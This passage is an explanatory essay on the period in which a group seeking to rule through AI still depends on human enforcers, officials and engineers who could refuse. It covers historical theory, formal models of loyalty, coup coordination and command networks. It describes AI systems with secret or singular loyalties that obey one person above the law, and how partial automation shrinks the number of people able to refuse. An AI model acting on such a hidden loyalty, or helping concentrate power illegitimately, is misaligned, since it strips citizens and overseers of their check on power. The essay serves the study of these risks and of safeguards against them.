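# The period in which a would-be AI autocrat still needs human cooperation

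## What the window is and the argument for it

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think that one person or a small group could one day hold a state by force, using machines to do the work that soldiers, police and civil servants do now. Today, even a harsh dictatorship depends on people to carry out its orders, and those people sometimes stop. If AI does replace them, it will probably not replace them all at once, so there may be a period when a would-be autocrat has started to rely on machines but still needs certain people.

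That stretch is the window: the period in which a group seeking to rule through AI still needs people who could refuse to help. Those people include enforcers, who apply or threaten force on a ruler's orders (soldiers, police officers, guards), officials, who run the ministries, courts, taxes and elections, and engineers, who build and maintain the machines. The case for thinking that such a period exists goes like this:

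1. Anyone who wants to seize or hold a state depends on enforcers, officials and engineers.
2. These people can refuse, and if enough of them do, the attempt fails.
3. AI systems could take over their work, and could obey one person or a small group while doing it.
4. The replacement takes time and reaches some roles before others.
5. So there is a period in which a group is already working towards rule by machine and refusal can still stop it.

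The argument depends on two unstated conditions. Step 5 follows only if somebody attempts to seize power before the replacement is finished. A country could automate its army and ministries for ordinary reasons, such as cost or fear of a rival, and a leader could notice the opportunity afterwards. Nobody would then have asked the people who used to hold those jobs to do anything they might have refused. Premise 2 holds only if people realise that they are helping with a seizure of power.

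### Rulers and their helpers before AI

The first premise is old. In *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1552, the French jurist Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant has only the eyes, arms and feet his subjects lend him. He told them, "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed." This is poor advice for any single subject, because the tyrant can deal with one person who stops serving while the rest keep serving.

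Later in the essay, La Boétie gave a more useful account, in which four or five people keep the tyrant in power. Half a dozen have his ear, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand under the six hundred govern the provinces and handle the money. Through them, a hundred thousand people, or even millions, are tied to the tyrant. On this account, a tyrant needs a small circle, whose members need a larger one, but he doesn't need most people's consent. If machines did the work of the six thousand, the six hundred would have nobody to manage, and the tyrant would have much less reason to keep them happy.

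La Boétie also observed that ambitious people kept coming forward to serve tyrants, even though tyrants usually ruined their favourites in the end and did so in plain view. This should worry anyone who counts on people refusing to cooperate.

Almost two centuries later the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". By opinion he meant chiefly the belief that a government is useful and has a right to rule. The sultan of Egypt or the emperor of Rome, he wrote, might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his mamelukes (slave soldiers) or praetorian guard "like men, by their opinion".

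Hume argued that a tyrant cannot rule by fear alone because he is a single man whose "bodily force can reach but a small way". The rest of the fear he inspires depends on what each person thinks, or presumes that others think. In modern terms, this is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Hume's argument also assumes that a tyrant's own physical reach is limited, which would no longer be true of a man with ten thousand obedient machines.

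The political theorist Hannah Arendt anticipated this in *On Violence* (1969). She used "power" for people's ability to act together, which needs numbers, and "violence" for coercion with implements, which can do without numbers up to a point. She argued that a government always has better weapons than its opponents, but that this advantage lasts only while soldiers and police obey orders and are willing to shoot. In the Hungarian revolution, the arms changed hands within hours. "No government exclusively based on the means of violence has ever existed", she wrote, and even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. The one exception she allowed was robot soldiers, which would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man at a push button destroy anyone he liked.

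Arendt did not think refusal always wins. She expected "massacre and submission" if Gandhi had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. Like Hume, she gives more reason to look at the people who hold the weapons than to trust in a disarmed population that withdraws its consent. Her timing also deserves some caution, because *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969), an earlier version of the essay, repeated a forecast that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years".

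### The argument restated for AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar updated the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that even dictators need military personnel, civil servants and a broad workforce, and that this need spreads power through a society. Advanced AI would make it technically possible to replace all these people with systems that answer to one person. After a successful coup, the new ruler could even replace the supporters who helped carry it out.

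Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says in a line that Mike Magee quotes that the need for humans to carry out orders limits how repressive today's autocracies can be. If he is right, this need restrains even a ruler who never faces open mutiny, because he has to limit his orders to what his enforcers will carry out.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar assume AI systems that outperform the best human experts, for the same amount of computation, in fields that include weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. They also assume that these systems can do physical work through robots that fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. They estimate that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. They describe this as far beyond the AI of early 2025, though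 many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. The argument does not depend on a single dominant AI company, a particular political system, or developers having solved the problem of making AI pursue the goals they intend.

These assumptions fit the end of the window better than its middle, because they describe a world in which machines can already do nearly everything. The window covers the years before that, when machines can do some of the jobs. Forethought offers less detail about those years, beyond expecting that full automation "won't happen overnight".

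Premise 3 requires the machines to be obedient as well as capable. In the Forethought analysis, an AI system has a singular loyalty if it obeys one person or small group above laws and institutions. This can happen without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military rushes out robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, nobody settles which comes first, and in some circumstances the robots follow illegal orders. A secret loyalty is a loyalty to someone that the system's users and inspectors don't know about. Officers and legislators can argue about a singular loyalty before the robots are deployed, at least if the designers are open about it, but they can't do that with a secret loyalty.

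An AI system might also refuse. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, agrees with Forethought that people who grabbed power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers, officials and citizens to go along. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. If such training works, replacing a soldier with a machine does not automatically remove the check that the soldier provided. But this protects only against people who have to use the model unmodified. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to power, and a leader who can have a different system trained could leave out the refusal entirely.

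### Two kinds of coup

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, usually with part of the armed forces. According to Forethought, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. In a military coup, officers turn their troops on the government, and success depends mostly on what other soldiers do over the next few hours or days.

In an executive coup, a leader who is already in office removes the legal checks on their power. It is the extreme form of what political scientists call backsliding, where a head of state wears down those checks while working within the political system. The people whose cooperation matters are more often judges, election officials and civil servants. They tend to face a long series of small requests, few of which stand out as the one to refuse.

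Refusal can even backfire. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems deployed throughout the executive branch and has them put presidential directives first. Officials resign in protest, which empties the posts the president wanted to automate. The president replaces them with loyal AI, and the courts allow it.

### Seizing power, keeping it, and building the machines

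"Does a ruler still need people?" runs together three questions, and the answers differ.

A small group can be enough to seize power. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The support threshold is the smallest share of forces or staff whose active help lets a seizure succeed while the rest stand aside. Whether the rest stand aside matters as much as the active help. According to Forethought, mature democracies rarely see coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

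Keeping power takes many more people than seizing it, because somebody has to police the towns, collect the taxes and keep the electricity on. Arendt observed that even a foreign conqueror who has all the guns will usually try to set up a government of local collaborators. Forethought suggests that AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience useless after a coup. That would require machines throughout the economy, which is much harder than having enough machines to hold a capital city.

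The people who build the replacements must cooperate too, but they may do their part years before anyone tries to seize power. Roger Berkowitz discussed them in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), an essay that applies Arendt's passage on robot soldiers to drones. Someone must design, program and maintain the machines, he wrote, so no tyrant is fully autonomous. But programmers and electricians can justify their jobs to themselves far more easily than soldiers and secret agents can justify arresting and killing dissenters. The last people able to refuse may therefore be those with the least vivid reason to do so. Even they may eventually be replaced. Forethought also describes a company whose AI systems design weapons and whose robots build them, with no human workers left to raise the alarm.

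An argument can be sound for one of these questions and worthless for another. For example, a modern country's need for millions of workers is a decent reason to doubt that a tiny group could govern it for long, but hardly any reason to doubt that the group could take the presidential palace.

### When the window opens and closes

The window opens when a group starts trying to rule through AI but still needs other people's help to succeed. Before that, a ruler's dependence on others is just normal politics. It will be hard for outsiders to tell when the window opened, because a purchase of autonomous weapons looks much the same whether the buyer wants protection from a neighbouring country or power over its own parliament.

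The window closes when the people the group still needs can no longer stop it by refusing. This may happen well before automation is complete. If a few battalions can be enough to seize power, then a few battalions' worth of obedient machines might be enough, even with the rest of the army still human. Loyal machines could also coerce the people who remain. Staff lose most of their leverage once their substitutes are ready, even if the ruler has not dismissed anyone. The window may close at different times for the three questions. A group that takes the capital with machines might still need human engineers to run the power grid for years, and those engineers could bring down its rule even if they could not have prevented the seizure. Much then depends on whether the group seizes power first or automates first.

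How long all this takes depends on premise 4. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI might compress a century of technological progress into a decade, gives a reason to expect uneven progress. Abundant machine reasoning speeds up mathematics and computer science more than fields that wait on slow or expensive experiments. By analogy, AI would replace desk jobs in a ministry before street patrols, though extending the argument from research fields to state jobs is a stretch. But Forethought raises the possibility that once AI automates its own development, the various dangerous capabilities might arrive at around the same time.

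The window's length in calendar time may also overstate how much the people who would have to act could do in it. To illustrate a tenfold speed-up, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the technological change of the past century happening to people who are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Faster technological change does not by itself make soldiers and officials quicker to notice what is going on, find out what their colleagues think and decide together to refuse.

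No group has yet taken a state this way, so all the evidence about the window is indirect. Formal models can be used to work out what enforcers would do given certain payoffs and beliefs. They show which assumptions the result depends on, but not whether real soldiers fit those assumptions. Historical cases record what people did when a ruler asked them to shoot, sign or stand aside, though the replacements available in those cases were other people. Observation of armies, police forces, ministries and AI companies in 2026 establishes which jobs still need people now, but it goes out of date quickly. Scenarios like Forethought's can show that a sequence of events is coherent without showing that it is likely. Forecasts put dates and odds on the replacement of particular roles, but the dates can be very wrong. Arendt's source, for example, expected robot soldiers within a few years of 1969.

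## Models of loyalty when enforcers expect to be replaced

A soldier who helps someone seize power takes the risk first and collects most of the reward later, when the new ruler may no longer need him. If the soldier foresees this, he has a reason not to help, even though he and the ruler would both gain from a deal that held. This is a commitment problem, in which people do not believe a promise because its maker will later gain by breaking it.

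Economists and political scientists have modeled this problem for human rulers and armies, though none of the main models includes machines. In all of them, a ruler's promise is easier to believe if he will need the same people again, and automation would remove that need.

### Captains who can bring a leader down

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) imagines an island that yields its ruler a steady income. Challengers arrive at random times, and the ruler must beat each one in battle or lose the island. Leaders fight with the help of captains, who might command military units or, on a milder reading, deliver a district's votes. A leader with n captains beats a rival with m captains with probability nˢ/(nˢ + mˢ), where s measures how much numbers matter.

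A captain will fight only if the leader promises him an income of at least c(δ + λ)/p, where c is the captain's cost of fighting a battle, δ is the rate at which he discounts future pay, λ is the expected number of challenges per year, and p is the leader's chance of winning. The leader will keep this promise only if, once he has won, paying the captains leaves him better off than keeping the money. No judge has authority over him, so only the captains can punish him for breaking it.

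How much a leader loses by cheating a captain depends on whether the captains talk to each other. If each captain deals with the leader alone and never learns how he treats the others, the leader loses only the captain he cheats. Myerson calls a leader in this position absolute. If the captains meet at a court, cheating one of them can lose the leader the support of them all. A leader who loses their support falls at once if the court is strong. If it is weak, he keeps the island's whole income until the next challenger arrives.

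In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 a year, c is 5, δ is 0.05, s is 1.5, and a challenger comes every five years on average. If each leader can negotiate the coalition that suits him best, he chooses 30 captains and pays them 2.5 a year each, or 83% of the income in total. Once he rules, his discounted future income is worth 100 if he keeps paying all 30, but 360 if he cheats them all and lives off the island until the next challenge. If only a weak court restrains him, the captains expect him to cheat and none of them join. If he instead gives them a strong court, through which they can remove him, cheating is worth nothing and he can recruit all 30.

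Myerson also points out that a leader who could replace his captains at no cost would have no reason to pay any of them. Similarly, as the rate of challenges, λ, falls towards zero, the number of captains that an absolute leader, or one with a weak court, can credibly promise to pay also falls towards zero.

### Supporters who fear a new leader's choices

In selectorate theory, a leader stays in power by keeping a winning coalition happy. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, describe a coalition of W people drawn from the selectorate, the S people who have a real say in choosing leaders. Everyone benefits from public goods, but only coalition members get private ones, such as opportunities for corruption. A challenger tries to lure at least one member away, and in the model a single defection is enough to bring the leader down.

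The challenger can offer a defector everything in the treasury today, an offer that a speaker in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* summed up as "rob the palace blind". But he cannot promise to keep the defector on. Once in office, he will rebuild the coalition around the people he likes best, and nobody knows yet who they are. Each member of the selectorate therefore has a W/S chance of a lasting place, where W is the size of the coalition and S is the size of the selectorate. With a coalition of 50 and a selectorate of 5,000, that chance is one in a hundred.

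The incumbent stays in power if the steady rewards he offers are worth at least as much as the challenger's single large payment plus a small chance of private rewards afterwards. He can therefore keep his supporters while paying them less than the challenger would pay today. The smaller W is relative to S, the less he has to spend.

In the original theory, a new leader reshuffles the coalition immediately. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) makes the process gradual. The leader slowly learns which supporters she trusts, and keeps assuring each one that she likes them until she replaces them. The paper gives the example of Kim Jong-Un, who ousted his uncle about a year after consolidating power, although the uncle had been instrumental in putting him there. Supporters who survive the early years become more confident of their places, and the leader can then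 pay them less.

In selectorate theory, supporters' fear of losing their place in the ruling coalition usually protects whoever is already in office. This fear hinders a colonel plotting against the government but helps a president carrying out an executive coup, at least until the president's supporters begin to suspect that he will drop them.

### Soldiers who act before the cuts

*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models soldiers who can take power themselves. The other players are a rich elite and a poorer majority of citizens, and the elite may create an army to repress the citizens. If repression fails, the citizens form a democracy that inherits an army it doesn't need. It cannot disband the army for one period, but everyone knows it will do so afterwards.

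If the soldiers stay in barracks, they collect one more round of pay and then become ordinary workers. If they attempt a coup, they give up that pay, but with probability γ they win permanent military rule and share out everything the state can collect. They stay loyal only if their last round of pay is at least

β/(1 − β) × γ × (pay under military rule − a worker's income in a democracy),

where β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to the next period compared with this one. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the democracy always prefers to pay this if it can. But one round of pay has to make up for a lifetime's loss, and if a coup is likely enough to succeed, the state's entire revenue won't cover it. The soldiers then attempt a coup, even though a binding promise of future pay would have left both sides better off.

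Suppose, using invented numbers, that β is 0.9, pay under military rule is 3, and a worker's income is 1. If a coup has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, the democracy must pay each soldier 1.8 to prevent it. If the chance is three in ten, the required pay rises to 5.4, but the state can pay at most 3. An elite that will continue to need its army can keep soldiers loyal for about 1.1 when a coup has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, because they expect the pay to continue.

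A foreign threat makes the new democracy safer in this model. A country with a dangerous neighbour will still need soldiers next year, so the soldiers can believe its promise to keep paying them.

### Applying the models to machines

This step is entirely inference. If machines will fight all of a ruler's later battles, then in Myerson's terms he loses nothing by cheating his captains. Even a strong court can't protect them, because they can no longer bring him down. Replacing them with machines loyal only to him would free the ruler from having to satisfy captains at all, whereas new human captains would still need to be satisfied and would have noticed what happened to the old ones.

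*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders rely on far fewer supporters. A current supporter would have to estimate his chance of a place in that smaller coalition. Long service wouldn't reassure him much, because a general who has learned over fifteen years that the ruler likes him still doesn't know whether the ruler will need him.

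Automation would also weaken soldiers' usual protection against mistreatment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that a government cannot antagonise its security forces too much, because they could overthrow it or let others do so. If machines handle foreign defence as well, soldiers lose the reason they have in Acemoglu's model to trust a promise of future pay.

All this gives enforcers a motive to resist while they still can, but they might not do it by refusing orders. The soldiers in that model respond to the prospect of cuts with a coup of their own. An army that expects robots to replace it might defend the constitution, or it might install a general who promises to cancel the robot program.

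### A worked example

The following example is invented. An enforcer who cares only about his own prospects serves if

p(wT + kB − (1−k)L) − (1−p)P > R.

The seizure of power succeeds with probability p. If it does, the enforcer earns yearly pay w for the T years in which the ruler still needs him. After that, the ruler keeps his promise with probability k and gives the enforcer a reward B. Otherwise the ruler discards him, and he suffers a loss L. If the seizure fails, he suffers a punishment P. If he refuses to take part, he gets R.

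Let p = 0.6, w = 1, T = 3, B = 10, L = 5, P = 8 and R = 0. The left-hand side is then 9k − 4.4, so the enforcer gains from serving only if k exceeds about 0.49, meaning he must think it roughly as likely as not that the ruler will keep his word. The numbers are made up, so the 0.49 itself isn't significant, but it is useful to see what raises or lowers the threshold.

| Change to the example | Chance of a kept promise needed for service to pay |
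| --- | --- |
| No change | 0.49 |
| Refusing costs 2 (R = −2) | 0.27 |
| Refusing brings a gain of 2 (R = 2) | 0.71 |
| Success has a 0.8 chance | 0.27 |
| Success has a 0.35 chance | Even a certain promise is not enough |
| The ruler needs the enforcer for one year | 0.62 |
| The ruler needs the enforcer for ten years | 0.02 |

A modest penalty for refusing nearly halves the trust a ruler needs. So does raising the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8, and that chance depends largely on what the other enforcers do.

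If automation is slow, an enforcer may expect ten good years before he is discarded, and he will serve almost regardless of what happens afterwards. Slow automation therefore gives enforcers more time to refuse but weakens their reason to do so. The argument that they should refuse because they will be replaced is most persuasive to those who expect to be replaced soon.

### Reasons to serve anyway

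A ruler might avoid the problem by paying up front. In the example, a bonus of 4.4 at the moment of service, which the enforcer keeps whatever happens, makes up for a complete lack of trust in the ruler. In Myerson's model, an absolute leader can similarly win over a new captain with an advance equal to the pay the captain would expect to earn before the next challenge. The ruler needs the money before he controls the state, which is easier for a sitting president or a rich company than for a colonel. An enforcer who gets the bonus too early can take it and refuse to serve. If the bonus sits in a bank that the ruler will soon control, the enforcer still has to trust the ruler not to take it back.

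A short horizon does not by itself make the enforcer in the example willing to serve. If he ignores everything beyond the third year, he ignores the promised reward along with the danger, and service is worth −1.4 to him. He still refuses if there is no penalty for refusing, but he serves if the penalty is 2. During a coup, when soldiers may have only hours to decide, threats will probably influence them more than any promise about the years ahead.

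The ruler could also promise supporters that the machines will replace other people but not them. Supporters know that he can promise this to everyone, just as the leader in Melnick's model reassures everyone. Suppose that he will really keep 50 people and that his recruits believe he will choose them at random. With the 0.49 threshold, he can recruit about a hundred people, which may be enough for a small plot but is too few for an occupation.

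A better argument for believing him is that generosity might cost him almost nothing. Myerson's captains take 83% of the island's income, so their ruler is strongly tempted to cheat them. The ruler of an automated economy could give ten thousand former helpers a very comfortable retirement for a tiny share of its income. He might still want to get rid of helpers who were dangerous to him, and a security chief who knows how the seizure worked has more to fear from this than a retired sergeant with no troops. So k could be fairly high for the lower ranks, and the commitment problem may be worst for the people closest to the ruler.

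Everything so far assumes that enforcers know what is going on. An enforcer who does the calculation uses the k he believes in, which will be close to 1 if he has never thought about replacement. Someone who does not realise he is helping with a seizure of power won't do the calculation at all.

Finally, enforcers may expect machines to replace them whoever rules. This is the most serious objection because it changes the value of refusing. If a lawful government would discard the enforcer as harshly as the autocrat would, then R is −5 and he does better by serving, even if he is certain that the autocrat is lying. If replacement by a lawful government would leave him only 1 worse off, because he gets a pension and can still vote and sue, the threshold is 0.38. The prospect of replacement deters him from serving only to the extent that the autocrat would treat him worse than a lawful government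 would. A democracy that automated its army and treated its former soldiers badly would therefore make it easier for a plotter to recruit enforcers.

### Making the promise credible

A ruler whose promises people don't trust might use AI to enforce them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that advanced AI could let people make strongly binding commitments of indefinite length. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), AI agents could serve as commitment devices that act on complex conditions, but they could also enable extortion and leave people with no recourse when something goes wrong. In principle, a ruler could give his machines a standing instruction to pay the old guard and to reject any order to harm them. If the old guard trusted the machines to follow it, k would be close to 1 and the commitment problem would be solved.

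Before soldiers could trust the system, somebody would have to inspect it, rule out a secret loyalty to the ruler, and make sure that he could not retrain it or build another one later. Soldiers can't do this themselves, and the engineers who could do it may work for him. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways that advanced AI systems might bind themselves and the practical problems with these methods.

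*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a comparable problem between countries: how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a lead in AI against them. The proposals include appointing people with a record of restraint, writing down procedures for using AI systems, and opening secret programmes to more oversight. Appointments alone might be weak evidence, since outsiders may not be able to tell how committed the appointees are to restraint. A plotter is in a worse position than the United States, because the openness that would reassure his recruits would also expose the plot. This is less of a problem for a president who is dismantling checks in public, since he has less to hide.

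Shared control looks more promising for the people who get some of it. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, and so strengthen potential challengers. By that standard, stock in an AI company is poor security, because its value depends on courts that the ruler may control. A veto over the machines' actions would be much better, if it lasted, and would give a group of supporters something like Myerson's strong court.

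But shared control would make the seizure easier to organise, and the result would be rule by a small group instead of one person. The group would also have reason to stay small. In Myerson's example, a single leader would hire 30 captains, but oligarchs who split the proceeds equally settle on 18 members because each new member takes a full share. Ordinary soldiers would be outside the arrangement and have only a promise from its members.

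It is also unclear whether a power-sharing deal within a junta would hold. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, an essay on bargains about the world after artificial general intelligence, concludes that power-sharing deals between countries would need far stronger means of enforcement than exist now. Members of a junta would have even less outside help if one of them broke the deal.

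### How far the models reach

The worked example lets enforcers only serve or refuse, but real enforcers have other options. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, stresses that an army can betray a dictator without staging a coup, by failing to fend off an uprising. Standing aside is usually safer than openly refusing, so R could differ for the same officer depending on how he refuses.

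People care about more than pay and punishment. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, one of the researchers behind the coup analysis in the previous section, says that leaders who want to remove the checks on their power have to find justifications that supporters can rally behind, because the people who carry out their policies have some ethical standards. In the example, a conscience has the same effect as a large gain from refusing, and if that gain is above 4.6, no promise is enough. Belief in the cause has the opposite effect, because a true believer gets much of his reward from the victory itself, whether or not the ruler keeps his word.

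Political scientists have tested parts of these theories. Melnick and colleagues, for instance, found that leaders provide fewer public goods the longer they stay in power, as their model predicts. This finding offers some support for the general picture of leaders and coalitions, but no estimate of how much a police officer in 2026 would trust a promise about 2030.

The models also assume that supporters can foresee how a leader will rule. Myerson acknowledges that Ivan the Terrible and Stalin abused their own courtiers, and treats such tyrannies as exceptions in which early supporters failed to foresee this. He may be right, but if Stalin's early backers could misjudge him that badly, a modern officer could misjudge a leader who promises to use robots only at the border.

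## Models of how little support a seizure needs

In the worked example, the enforcer's choice depended heavily on the seizure's chance of success, which depends on what the other enforcers do. If each of them is waiting to see what the rest will do, a small group that moves first can lead the whole army to join the seizure, including soldiers who would have preferred the old government.

### Why officers back the likely winner

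The political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game in *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) explains that earlier writers had treated a coup either as a battle, won by the better fighters, or as a violent sort of election, won by the side with more supporters. Singh interviewed officers from both sides of coups in Ghana. Most said that they had backed the side they expected to win, for their own sake and that of the soldiers under them, and that their political beliefs had little to do with the choice.

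According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh models this with the "battle of the sexes", a standard game in which two people want to end up in the same place but disagree about where. In the version below, which uses invented payoffs, officer A prefers the government and officer B prefers the plotters.

| | B backs the government | B backs the plotters |
| --- | --- | --- |
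| A backs the government | A gets 3, B gets 2 | Both get 0 |
| A backs the plotters | Both get 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

The two stable outcomes are those in which the officers take the same side, because neither can then gain by switching alone. A dislikes the plotters but will back them if he thinks the chance that B will do so is above 60%. Even if B disliked the plotters as much as A does, it would still be stable for both to back them, since each would do so because he expected the other to.

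So the plotters' main job is to change what officers expect of each other. This is why they try to capture the radio station. Singh thinks they should use it to announce that they have already won, rather than to argue that their cause is just. A broadcast creates common knowledge, because every officer hears it and knows that the others have heard it too. If nobody then objects, each officer can take the others' silence for support. Singh calls this kind of bluff "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook.

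Davidson used the theory in his AXRP interview to explain how a minority can win. The host, Daniel Filan, couldn't see how a third of an army would beat the other two thirds. Davidson agreed it wouldn't if the two thirds all knew they were on the same side. But if they were unsure of each other, even a tenth of the army might convince them that everyone else had accepted the new leader. They couldn't easily meet to compare views, because it is dangerous to be seen opposing whoever seems to be in charge.

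The support a seizure needs therefore depends on who provides it, not on a fixed share of the headcount. Capozza's *When Coups Win* models coups as coordination among elites whose weight comes from arms, command and proximity. In this model, extra numbers add nothing. On that view, the right ten per cent of an army could be enough, while troops guarding a distant border would be no use.

Singh's theory has some trouble explaining people who don't care who is winning. The Ghanaian plotters of 1967 had spread enough confusion to discourage senior officers from opposing them, but, as The Strategy Bridge points out, mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. Orbach also objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that ideology shapes what officers expect of each other. In the German plot of July 1944, for instance, both sides assumed that soldiers would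 not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive. The theory probably describes hesitant officers fairly well in countries where coups are familiar, but it is less clear how well it would describe an army whose officers assume their colleagues will defend the constitution.

A leader attempting an executive coup starts with an advantage here, because he is already in office and people already expect him to be obeyed. He doesn't have to persuade anyone to change sides, and he stays in office until his opponents coordinate against him.

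### Ten per cent loyal, ninety per cent idle

Later in the AXRP interview, Filan suggested that a coup would be hard to start if AI systems were as diverse in their loyalties as people are. Davidson countered that 10% of the systems would be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% were disposed to do nothing in a chaotic constitutional crisis.

The 90% that stay idle in Davidson's argument are AI systems. In a partly automated army, many of them would be people, so the argument would need people to stay idle too. The AI systems could stay idle for innocent reasons. To prevent coups, officials might well adopt a prudent-sounding rule that military AI must stand down whenever it is unclear who the lawful authority is. That rule would also help anyone whose own AI systems did not follow it.

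Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an army has 100 equal units. Ten consist of machines loyal to a plotter, and it would take 20 units to defeat them. The commander of a human unit gains 1 if he resists and the government survives, loses 4 if he resists and the plotter wins, and gets 0 if he stays in barracks. He will therefore resist only if he thinks the chance of success is above 80%.

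If the 90 units that don't obey the plotter are all human, they can defeat the plotter, but they will stay in barracks unless they expect each other to fight. If machines that stand down in a crisis replace 65 of the 90, the government needs 20 of the remaining 25 human units to win, so a commander must be confident that nearly all his colleagues will fight before he moves. If machines replace ten more, the 15 human units left are too few to win even if they all fight. The period in which the plotter needs human cooperation to seize power has then ended, although 15% of the army is still human and only 10% of it obeys the plotter.

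This plotter doesn't need enforcers' help and only wants them to stay in barracks, which is also the safest course for them. They therefore can't defeat his seizure just by withholding their help, as the basic argument for the window assumes they can. Paine stresses that an army can bring down a dictator by standing aside during an uprising, but if it stands aside while loyal machines take the capital, the machines win. To stop them, the people who remain would have to fight or at least shut the machines down, which is much more to ask of a frightened officer than declining an order.

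The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that officers would stay passive. In Capozza's model, undecided officers act early, because the winners of a coup purge the losers. If that is right, few officers will stay neutral for long, and the result depends on which side they join. Their reasons for restraint may also differ when the opponent is a machine. According to The Strategy Bridge, Singh found that coups are rarely bloody because officers don't want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause or fire on their own army. An officer might be willing to fire on a robot, but he would still be risking his own soldiers, while the plotter would be risking equipment.

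The plotter also needs to be sure of his 10%. Davidson expects a real automated military to use hundreds of AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, with contractors and security staff looking for flaws. He doesn't know whether an AI company could make all these systems obey a small group, and thinks it might be very hard. He says success would be much less clear if a rival company's AI controlled half the military. This is easier for a head of state, who can openly demand that the systems obey him.

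These models apply only to taking power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with how it ruled. Having ten loyal units in a hundred would not have prevented this unless machines could also have done the work of the people who had stopped cooperating.

### Command as a network of people who can refuse

The 10% argument is about how small a share of the force might be decisive. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, offers a way to think about the separate question of how many people have to go along before a commander can use that share.

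Torges describes an army as a network in which each node, so far a person, receives an order, breaks it into smaller orders and passes them down. "Take this island" eventually becomes an instruction to steer one ship to one point. The network works only if the nodes usually obey. But each person has a little room for judgment and can question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it as plainly unlawful, so a corrupt order from the top doesn't automatically reach everyone below.

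Replacing people with perfectly obedient machines removes those chances to refuse. Torges sees the process starting at the bottom, with drones that replace the human wingmen of a crewed aircraft. Next, a lead machine would take a general objective and direct a whole swarm by itself, moving the human up a level. If this continued, one person would command a network that carried out any order. The danger grows well before that point, because it depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force.

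Suppose that in a toy hierarchy a commander has five subordinates, each of them has five, and each of those has five more, for a total of 155 people below the commander. The table shows how many of them must cooperate if the commander needs three of the five branches, or only one.

| Levels automated | People needed for three branches | People needed for one branch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93 | 31 |
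| Lowest level | 18 | 6 |
| Lowest two levels | 3 | 1 |
| All three levels | 0 | 0 |

Automating only the lowest level cuts the number of people the commander needs by about four fifths. If the rest of the army also stands aside, so that one branch is enough, the commander needs six people instead of 93. If each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is under 1% with 93 people but 74% with six.

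Singh's theory complicates the count because real refusals aren't independent. Ninety-three officers who all follow the same few colleagues may give little more protection than those colleagues do. But one public refusal near the top can also set off many others. The people who remain after the lowest level is automated are senior, so each of them can hold back a large part of the force, as long as the machines take orders only through them. If the commander can give the machines orders directly, refusals by the officers in between have no effect.

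Torges looks to nuclear weapons for remedies, since nuclear states have long had to deal with overwhelming force in very few hands. He describes three kinds of safeguard:

- *Integrity of command* means that the force acts only on genuine orders, for example because it checks them cryptographically.
- *Containment* limits how much of the force any one node can reach, and avoids flaws that all the machines share.
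- *Soundness of command* is a check on the orders themselves. More than one party must agree to commit the force, or nodes further down can refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Commanders have good reason to want the first two, which protect their control against hackers and malfunctioning machines. They often resist soundness of command because it constrains them, and it usually can't be introduced without their agreement. But it is the one that matters most when the plotter is the lawful commander. His order to surround the parliament would pass every test of authenticity because he did give it.

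Forethought has proposed several checks of this sort. Lower-ranking officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general would need their cooperation to use a large force. Alternatively, an order to a large group could require several people's approval, and a court could have the power to veto it. A legislature might be able to impose such rules on an unwilling commander as a condition of paying for the weapons, but it would have much less leverage once he had the weapons.

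### Resisters can coordinate too

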